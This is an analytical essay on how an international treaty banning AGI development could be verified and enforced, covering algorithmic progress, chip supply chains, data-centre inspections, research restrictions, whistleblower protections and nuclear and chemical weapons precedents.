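Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same result. Together, these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. They then trained models of various sizes with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and with the older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew as they used more compute. If the trend continued up to 2023 compute budgets, the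 switch to the transformer alone would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

In total they could account for a gain of about 3,400-fold. Most of it came from the transformer and from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. Both help more at larger scale, so some of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas may have been developers applying more compute to ideas they already had. For tiny runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. Researchers also use large experiments to discover which ideas work at scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, including legal ones, may substantially slow the improvement of methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* also says that the gains would have looked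 much smaller if compute had not grown.

This is probably the most encouraging recent result for an enforcer, but it comes from small experiments in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about large models extend the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude.

Scale dependence could also work against the ban. Gundlach and colleagues write *f*(*C*) for the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed, so a run that used to take *C* FLOP now takes *C*/*f*(*C*). If AGI would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the relevant saving is *f*(10^28), which is very large for a method that works better at scale. Such a method would be harder to discover under a ban, because its advantage hardly shows in small experiments. But if somebody did discover it, the amount of hardware to be watched would drop all at once.

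Better data may matter more than better algorithms. According to Epoch AI, much of the recent improvement probably comes from filtering training data and having AI models write new data for the tasks developers care about. Capabilities rose over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which fits this explanation. A limit on cluster size would do less to stop people from improving data, since much of that work needs no large training runs.

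Limits on chips would therefore slow progress without ending it. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that governments would probably need to restrict some research to hold AI back for more than a few months. The draft would ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips. The ban on chip research should be easier to enforce. But restrictions on human researchers would not stop an existing AI model from looking for better methods on whatever chips its owner was allowed to keep.

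Progress under a ban would probably be slower and less steady. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. An enforcer might see no change for a decade and then lose a margin of that size in a week. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make people forget a published method. The draft lets the head of its technical body lower the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the approval of the United States and China. But inspectors would still have to find all the newly forbidden clusters, and Scher and colleagues think this may become quite difficult for clusters of fewer than about 100 chips.

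### Who would have to be watched?

At the chip speeds in the example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 3,200 H100s a year. The chips alone cost about $100 million at 2025 prices, so the enforcer could concentrate on states and large firms. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 32 chips a year. Those chips cost about $1 million, which small companies, university departments and criminal groups could afford. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes one chip four months, so the enforcer would have to consider private individuals.

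The next table shows how many years would pass before 10^22 FLOP was enough to train an AGI. The slowest rate, 1.2-fold a year, is only an example of how fast progress might continue under a fairly effective ban on research.

| Compute an AGI needs when the ban begins | Methods improve 1.2-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 25 years | 4 years | 2 years |
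| 10^26 FLOP | 51 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10^28 FLOP | 76 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 10^30 FLOP | 101 years | 17 years | 8 years |

If Byrnes is right, the first row is too optimistic. If Cotra's highest figure were right, the threefold rate would still reduce the requirement from 10^41 to 10^22 FLOP in about 40 years. But extrapolating a trend over 19 orders of magnitude is unreliable, and physical limits or a shortage of good ideas might stop it long before then.

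The amount of hardware to be watched also depends on the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that continued while the compute needed fell threefold a year, each year's new chips would be enough for 7.5 times as many dangerous clusters as the previous year's. The draft lets the leading powers cap chip production, which would stop the growth in sales. A rival might also split a training run among several clusters, each small enough to be legal. Barnett thinks advances in this technique could force the enforcer to lower the size limit or monitor internet traffic.

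The speed of progress matters more than the starting point. If an AGI needs 10^30 FLOP when the ban begins instead of 10^24, an enforcer facing threefold yearly progress gains about 13 years. Slowing yearly progress from threefold to 1.2-fold adds 21 years even if AGI needs only 10^24 FLOP, and 84 years if it needs 10^30. An enforcer who wants to watch only states and large firms for as long as possible should therefore put at least as much effort into slowing research as into controlling chips.

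If research escapes control, data-centre inspections will eventually miss machines that can train a dangerous model. Barnett expects compute-based controls to become unworkable once a single consumer GPU is enough to train such a model. The enforcer would then have to monitor the owners of ordinary computers or find another way to maintain the ban. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so.

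## How could the world's chips and data centres be inspected?

Inspectors would have to control new chips as factories make them, find the chips that people already own, and check how the owners use them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the draft by Scher and colleagues and an Oxford report led by Ben Harack. Most of them use nearly the same methods. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of new chips and known data centres even if dangerous training comes to need less hardware. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

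### New chips

ASML's lithography machines print tiny patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light, and TSMC uses them to make about 90% of the most advanced processors. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor and is made only by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also dominates packaging, the step that joins the processor to the memory. Scher and colleagues say that most AI chips are made with one generation of TSMC's technology, which probably only two or three plants can run.

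Under their draft, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation at a declared site. A factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but selling chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. The draft is stricter about machines because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep making chips for many years. Inspectors could tell AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

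Inspectors have monitored factories before, under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. They were stationed at the gates of former missile plants but were not allowed inside. They weighed every departing vehicle large enough to hold a missile and x-rayed some of these vehicles. A person can carry an AI chip out in a bag, so chip inspectors would need to work inside the plant and count the chips it makes.

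Stopping chip production altogether would be simpler. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated dozens of measures for technological readiness. They gave their highest rating to checking that a factory has shut down, which satellite images and electricity use would reveal, but only a medium rating to inspecting a working one. However, a shutdown would also prevent anyone from getting new AI chips for harmless uses.

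The supply chain is also becoming less narrow, because China is building its own. Huawei's leading chip is roughly comparable to an H100, and US officials estimated that the company could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. That many H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about six days. Under a treaty, inspectors would therefore need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's. After a pivotal act that China opposed, the enforcer could not stop Chinese production just by cutting off exports.

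A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a plant able to make frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret. This could change if less advanced chips became good enough, but even then they expect the factory to be easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

If inspectors controlled all new chips, they would need to succeed in finding hidden ones only once, at the start of the ban. Hidden chips would gradually fail, and their owners could not replace them. Permanent monitoring could then concentrate on a few factories and the declared data centres, which is much more modest than continually searching the whole world. But this depends on almost no chips escaping for decades, and existing export controls have let far more through.

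### Chips already sold

Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up one network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, enough to perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days.

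Even without smuggling, nobody has a complete list of who owns the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies. Of the rest, about 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect further work to trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those chips presumably have many owners, most of whom are not hiding anything, so the largest hidden cluster is probably far smaller than a million chips.

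It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI looked only for the largest data centres, and those it has located hold 15% of the chips.

Scher and colleagues would begin by making owners report every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. National authorities would compare these reports with the manufacturers' sales records and question the people who build and cool data centres. The authorities would also offer to buy chips, including broken ones that somebody might repair, and run sting operations against smugglers. Foreign inspectors would check samples of the records to make sure the authorities were searching properly.

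Some governments could also demand records from data centres abroad. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by investment. American law can reach those operators, but it is unlikely to help with a secret site run by a foreign state.

The search would be much easier if chips reported their own location. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Two months later Barnett and colleagues gave secure location tracking their lowest readiness rating, which they reserve for technology without a working prototype. A software update could add a weaker form of tracking to existing chips, but an owner with something to hide could choose not to install it.

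### Moving chips into declared sites

Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only the MIRI draft would gather chips into monitored facilities. Any set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be at a site its government had declared. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters, below roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, would have to move, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud computing customers already do.

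Each country would keep a register of its clusters, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update it at least every 90 days. Owners would give two weeks' notice before moving a chip. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to get from an international airport to any site within 12 hours.

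Under the plan, inspectors would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The rest could take two years. These deadlines are close to the time a cluster of each size would need to perform 10^24 FLOP, so most owners would have little chance to finish a forbidden run before inspectors arrived. But the treaty text gives countries only 120 days to find and move every cluster, which is hard to reconcile with the two years the appendix allows for the smallest.

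Gathering the chips together has another advantage for the enforcer. If a country breaks the agreement, others know which buildings to disable.

### Checking what the chips do

A declared data centre could still be training an AGI. Article VII of the draft lists several methods that inspectors would combine to check for this.

The simplest method is to station inspectors in data centres. This is already normal in some industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. In a data centre, inspectors could count chips, examine the cables and confirm that a machine is off, but they could not see what a running chip is computing. Tamper-proof cameras would record whether anyone moved or rewired the chips when no inspector was in the room.

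Inspectors can learn more by using sensors to check what the chips have computed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes a method in which a cluster's owner declares every job it has run. Inspectors then estimate the chips' total computation from their power use and check that the declared jobs add up to it. But in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1% error in the estimate could conceal the work of 1,000 chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 12 days. A more precise method is to attach a device to the network to copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job.

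Network measurements also help to tell training from inference. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and must constantly exchange updates to its weights. In inference, a few chips can answer a request without involving the others. With the methods of 2025, training therefore needs much faster connections. Inspectors could require slow cables between chips, so that the data centre could run existing models but not train large new ones.

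This distinction is becoming less clear. In much of today's post-training, a model produces huge numbers of answers, which is inference, and its weights are then adjusted according to which answers were good. Researchers are also looking for training methods that need less communication, though the draft would ban that research. Slow cables also wouldn't stop someone from running a finished model that is already dangerous. In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not yet capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence just by running. Claude's choices in AI research have improved greatly since then, so that judgment now looks less reliable.

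The chips could also help to monitor themselves. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could record what the chip does. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also discusses chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, and chips with a built-in limit on computation. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China switch off chips remotely if they could not verify what the chips were doing.

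None of this could yet withstand a determined state. Some AI chips already have secure boot, but Baker and colleagues think that attackers could probably defeat the current versions, and an inspector may not trust the company that made the chip. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and in November 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Putting the mechanisms into existing chips might take another year or two.

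Finally, inspectors can repeat part of a declared job. The owner hands over the code and data, along with copies of the model from various stages of training. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen sections on a computer that both sides trust and check that the results match. They could do this using technology that keeps the model itself secret from them. To hide a different job, the owner would have to invent a false one that used the same amount of computation and gave the right results. Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an open problem. The same program can also give slightly different results each time it runs, so inspectors would have to tolerate small discrepancies.

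If all these methods leave too much doubt, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because one operator can cut the power to a whole facility. It also needs less new technology than any other part of Article VII. In July 2026 they still described the more elaborate methods as unfinished, so a ban that began in late 2026 would depend mainly on people inside the buildings. Owners would also have to switch off many chips that governments and companies want to use.

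Military data centres are a particular weakness. The draft allows lighter physical access to sensitive sites, partly so that armed forces and intelligence agencies will accept it, but these are also where a government would most naturally put a secret project. Inspectors would still have to confirm that no dangerous work was happening at these sites, and the draft leaves the details for later negotiation.

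### How small a cluster could stay hidden?

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and that those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about those with 1,000. They admit that their own limit of 16 would be hard to enforce, because data centres with fewer than 100 are hard to find.

Small clusters are harder to spot from above, mainly because they produce less heat. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that size stands out, since only 3% of small and medium-sized commercial buildings in the United States have one. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary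 air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten support this with results from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In a test, it recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so 10 megawatts is not a firm lower limit. But nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state making a serious effort could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

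Electricity records have similar limits. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which a state might be able to generate secretly. The paper also says that the computing power AI chips get from each watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If this continued for five years, a 10-megawatt site would hold the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s instead of 10,000. Inspectors who relied on heat and power would then miss clusters ten times as powerful as those they would miss today. This is one reason the draft would ban designing more efficient chips.

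Size also determines how long a project has to stay hidden. Suppose inspectors have the same chance *d* of finding a cluster in each month (or day, or year) that it operates. Its chance of escaping for *n* months is then (1 − *d*)^*n*. In the earlier example, an enforcer had to stop 99 out of 100 attempts to keep the yearly risk at 0.1%. The last column below shows the *d* needed to find 99 out of 100 clusters before they finish a run of 10^26 FLOP.

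| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 33% a day |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 117 days | 70% a month |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | 76% a year |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | 13% a year |

The figures for the big clusters overstate the risk. A large data centre takes many months to build, so inspectors have time to find it before it starts running, and a real project would need many experiments as well as the final run. If AGI needs 10^26 FLOP or more, a cluster small enough to hide easily may be too slow to be useful. A cluster of about 10,000 chips is the difficult case, because a state could perhaps hide it and still finish within months.

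If AGI needs only 10^24 FLOP, detection is much harder. A cluster of 100 H100s would finish in 117 days, so inspectors would need a 70% chance each month of finding what looks like an ordinary air-conditioned container. None of the methods described so far comes close to that detection rate.

People who work on a secret training run might report it even if satellites miss it. Large runs need constant attention. Meta's run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite this as a reason why the sea floor would be an unlikely hiding place. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance per year of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one does so within a year. With ten people, the chance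 is under 10%. But a government would choose loyal staff and threaten them, so their decisions would not be independent. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though governments could set them up quickly. If AI systems could do more of the work, fewer people would have to know about the project.

A project might instead split its training among several distant sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that this would be very unlikely to stay secret. The sites have to communicate, and inspectors who find one may be able to trace the rest. This seems right for a company or a criminal group in a country that cooperates with inspectors. It is less convincing for a government that controls its own networks and can keep inspectors out.

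Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the long run. They designed their methods for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and they think nobody could prevent smaller violations indefinitely, because chips and methods keep improving. They think the purpose of verification is to monitor the most advanced AI and give people time to prepare defences before others catch up. They suggest that limits on chip production and research could extend that time, but would have serious drawbacks.

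*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between two AI powers holds only while each still has time to answer a secret advance by the other. A covert project can therefore break up the agreement if inspectors discover it too late, so none of the assessments above needs to show that such a project would stay hidden for decades.

### Challenge inspections

The draft lets a country request a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of a suspected undeclared site in another country. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year unless the treaty's Executive Council changes the limit.

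Twenty is very few for a random search. Koopmanschap and Barten quote an estimate that the world has between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres that use more than 100 kilowatts, and a hidden cluster might not be in any of them. Challenge inspections can therefore confirm a suspicion, but inspectors would still need intelligence to know where to look.

A more serious problem is that the MIRI draft requires its Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus, and the council's first members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Under the draft, a refusal would at least be suspicious, and both powers would continue to spy on each other. But it is surprising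 that a treaty meant to allow no failures would let the two most likely builders of an AGI turn inspectors away.

Even the stronger chemical rule went unused in the convention's first 25 years. No country requested a challenge inspection, although some publicly accused others of cheating. A country that requests one may have to reveal how it got its information, and it will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. This precedent is discouraging, although governments might be more willing to request inspections if they believed that a hidden project could kill everyone.

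### What nuclear and chemical inspectors have managed

Existing inspectorates show that permanent international inspection is possible at a modest price. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. It has over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container or moved equipment. Its inspection work costs roughly €150 million a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 500 staff and a budget of around €80 million. Countries have declared 97 former chemical weapons production facilities to it and have verifiably destroyed most of them.

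An agency the size of the IAEA could plausibly keep inspectors or cameras in every data centre above 10 megawatts. In 2023 there were probably between 335 and 1,325 of these, not all of them for AI. Covering every site above 100 kilowatts would mean monitoring 14 to 43 times as many places as the IAEA does now.

Iraq is the best-known failure. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Their rules had required them to check the declared material and gave them little power to look elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger protocol that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities in countries that accept it.

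Inspectors caught North Korea cheating in the early 1990s, when the IAEA found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match the evidence, which included intelligence from member states. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused and went on to build nuclear weapons. Other governments had more than a decade to respond after the cheating was detected, and they still did not stop the programme. Under a ban on AGI, they might have only a few months to respond to a violation.

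Much of the nuclear inspection system would work well for AI. Both nuclear weapons and AGI need scarce equipment from a few suppliers, and in both cases inspectors can seal declared sites and use intelligence to look for undeclared ones. The 1991 START I treaty is also a model for checking weapons' performance as well as their number. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the information needed to interpret it. Declaring and rerunning AI workloads would serve a similar purpose.

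Training an AI model leaves less physical evidence than enriching uranium. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth and identify in a laboratory, sometimes years later. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has been running a chatbot. If the owner deletes the records and moves the model elsewhere, an inspector who arrives afterwards may find nothing wrong.

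The IAEA also has more time to catch a violation. It aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material within a month to a year, depending on how much work is needed to turn the material into a bomb. A data centre can switch from permitted work to forbidden training almost at once, and 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit in three hours. The largest sites would therefore need continuous monitoring rather than occasional visits. The computation needed for an AGI is also likely to fall over time, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same.

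The INF Treaty shows the risk of ending inspections early. Its ban on missiles had no time limit, but its inspections ended in 2001, after 13 years. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a prohibited missile, which Russia denied, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Continued inspections might not have prevented a violation, because they covered only designated sites and Russia could have worked elsewhere. But without them, the two governments had no agreed way to visit a site and settle the dispute.

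## Could research, software and researchers be policed?

Even if inspectors found every large cluster in the world, someone with a few chips and a better method could still defeat the ban. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in training methods that went into two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It estimates that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed half of them. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without declaring them.

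The other half is more encouraging for an enforcer, because the innovations that took a lot of computing power have needed about twice as much each year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that some of the most valuable methods show little advantage in small experiments. But limits on chips would only slow research, so the draft also restricts research directly.

### What the draft would forbid

Article VIII of the draft covers better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across distant sites, new ways to make AI chips, and faster or more efficient chip designs. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, stays legal as long as it does not make AI more capable in general.

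An international Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the host country monitored it and let the division review it. Banned research would have to stop, and no country could support it anywhere by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. The ban covers so many kinds of support because developers could otherwise split a project among several legal systems. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third.

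The division could also redraw the categories as methods changed. It would need this power because nobody can list dangerous ideas in advance, but researchers could never be sure that a project that was legal this year would still be legal next year. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is simpler and harsher. It restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, whereas the MIRI draft restricts such work only if it would bring superintelligence materially closer. The narrower rule is easier to defend, but it requires somebody to judge in advance where a line of research will lead.

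Article IX would require each country to have an enforcement agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the boundary of restricted research, punishes violations, and gives people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. The United States and China would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it, and the person's own government could sit in to prevent mistreatment. Countries would track where these people worked. In the version on the book's website, countries would also track their "whereabouts", a record that a government could easily abuse. American and Chinese auditors would work inside the riskiest organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

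Article X protects whistleblowers. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, forbids retaliation against them and their families, and obliges countries to offer them asylum and safe passage.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) goes further and lists 28 ways to check that the restrictions are working. In declared laboratories, an AI system could read all the code and alert inspectors only when it found signs of forbidden work, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors could also check the code of every training run on a monitored cluster for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might make its discovery on a few hidden chips, but it would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and the new method would then appear in the code. This works only if the team has too few hidden chips for the final training run, and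 a good enough discovery could make those chips sufficient.

### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six developers' papers and allowed for companies that publish no such list. The group that matters most may be far smaller. In 2025 David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

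Suppose that one team of interviewers can see 200 people a year and wrongly suspects 1% of the innocent ones. For the last row, suppose also that 10 million people have basic skills.

| Group | People | Interview teams needed | Innocent people suspected each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Luan would trust to lead | 150 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 | 25 | 50 |
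| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | 350 | 700 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| People with basic AI skills | 10 million | 50,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose ten people in the group are cheating and the interviews catch nine. Among the 5,000, there would be 59 suspects, few enough to investigate closely, and about one in seven would be guilty. Among the 10 million, about one suspect in 11,000 would be guilty. The true error rate may also be higher than 1%. The CIA and the National Security Agency give all their staff polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

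The row that applies depends on what the enforcer fears. A project that continued today's methods would probably need people from the top of the table. A new kind of algorithm, like the one Byrnes expects, might come from someone who has never worked for an AI company or been to a conference, and interviews are a poor way to find such a person.

The right group to monitor would also change over a long ban. Researchers would retire, and the ban on teaching would make it harder to replace them. After a few decades, very few people might still have practical experience of training a frontier model. This part of the monitoring could become easier with time, at least if humans were still doing the research.

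The law would deter many people from doing frontier research. Scher guesses that effort on it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the guess speculative. For a workforce of 5,000, that would equal the effort of 50 to 500 people. They might achieve little if they were scattered and afraid to talk to one another, but a government that brought them into one building would have something like a complete laboratory, since the DeepSeek-V3 paper lists only 199 authors.

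### Secret bombs, unemployed scientists and a hidden weapons programme

The United States has controlled information about making nuclear weapons for 80 years. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, such information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out without seeing a government document. This is known as the "born secret" doctrine. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced the design together largely from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for about six months. Then a newspaper printed similar information, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The Supreme Court never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech.

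So the law delayed an outsider who had worked out the secret, but could not stop him from publishing it. The article did not lead to homemade hydrogen bombs, because a builder would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. The need for hardware limits who can use an AI method in the same way, but only while using it takes thousands of chips. Nuclear weapons research was also secret from the beginning, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for decades.

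Paying researchers may work better than silencing them. After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its weapons scientists were short of money, and other governments might have hired them. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept them employed in peaceful research and in contact with foreign colleagues. Scher and colleagues see it as a model for tracking AI researchers' jobs and rewarding those who stay within the law. AI researchers would cost much more. At $1 million a year each, 5,000 of them would cost $5 billion a year, roughly 30 times what the IAEA spends on inspections. That is still a small sum for governments that believe the alternative might be extinction. The centre's success is hard to judge because nobody can count the scientists who would otherwise have sold their skills. Paying scientists also does not help if their own government wants the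 weapon.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, which made vaccines and other civilian products while secretly developing plague, smallpox and anthrax as weapons. At its height it employed roughly 30,000 people. Western governments suspected this, especially after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but the convention had no inspectors to check. The first senior insider to reveal the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, about 15 years after it began. When British and American experts visited four of its sites in 1991, their hosts denied any weapons work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the country had broken the treaty.

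Biopreparat shows the risk of relying on whistleblowers. The calculation in the previous section gave each member of a secret project a 1% chance per year of reporting it. If Biopreparat employed an average of 10,000 people over those 15 years, it produced one important defector in 150,000 person-years, which makes 1% about 1,500 times too high. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the draft, because many of the staff did not know what the whole programme was for, the Soviet Union made it very hard to leave, and nobody had promised them asylum. But the Soviet Union kept a huge project going for much longer than it might take to build an AGI, and did not stop as soon as others found out.

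The draft's promise of asylum should improve the odds, and it has some precedent in a 1949 law that let the CIA bring up to 100 defectors a year into the United States, along with their families. Scher also suggests cash rewards, like those of the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher and colleagues are more hesitant, because a government might see such rewards as paying its citizens to betray it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in less than a year, far sooner than most of the technology for monitoring chips. Some researchers would also have a personal reason to speak up if they thought their own project might kill everyone, though the leaders of a secret project would presumably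 try not to hire them.

### Software that nobody can take back

An inspector can seal or destroy a chip, but a published method or a downloaded model exists in an unknown number of copies, and anyone who deletes one in front of an inspector may have another. The United States had this problem with encryption, which it controlled as a military technology until 1996. By then, people around the world had been using PGP, a strong encryption program written by an American programmer, for about five years.

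AI companies are already careful about what they publish. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR released *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Some valuable methods are therefore still secret, and a ban that began soon might keep them secret. Scher is not very hopeful about this, because such a secret is often a small piece of knowledge that is easy to pass on, companies probably cannot keep out a powerful state's spies, and the open research community may be only several months behind.

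It is unclear how much these secrets would help a rival. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the most capable models lead mainly because they were trained with more compute, and that secret methods add only modestly to that lead. So a rival with stolen methods but few chips would still be far from the frontier. But the study also finds that the compute needed to reach lower levels of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. If AGI eventually needed only modest compute, better methods would matter much more to a small hidden project.

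Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a more immediate difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took four to five times the training compute that the draft would allow. A treaty could forbid anyone to train another model like them, but it could not remove the existing ones from people's hard drives. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models as researchers in October 2026, including Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A ban signed that month would not have removed the existing copies of Kimi K2.5.

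Jaffe and Sherburn left Kimi K2.5 out of their main trend because it was not at the frontier. This shows how an early ban could still help. If the ban began before anyone released a dangerous model, the enforcer could tolerate older models because their weights do not improve by themselves, although their owners might learn to get more out of them.

Chips that run only approved models could help control models already released. The nearest precedent is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record. A rule requiring such chips would also have no effect on chips that inspectors had not found.

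### When AI systems do the research

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that just running the models of the time would not clearly advance superintelligence. Since then, AI systems have taken over a good deal of AI research.

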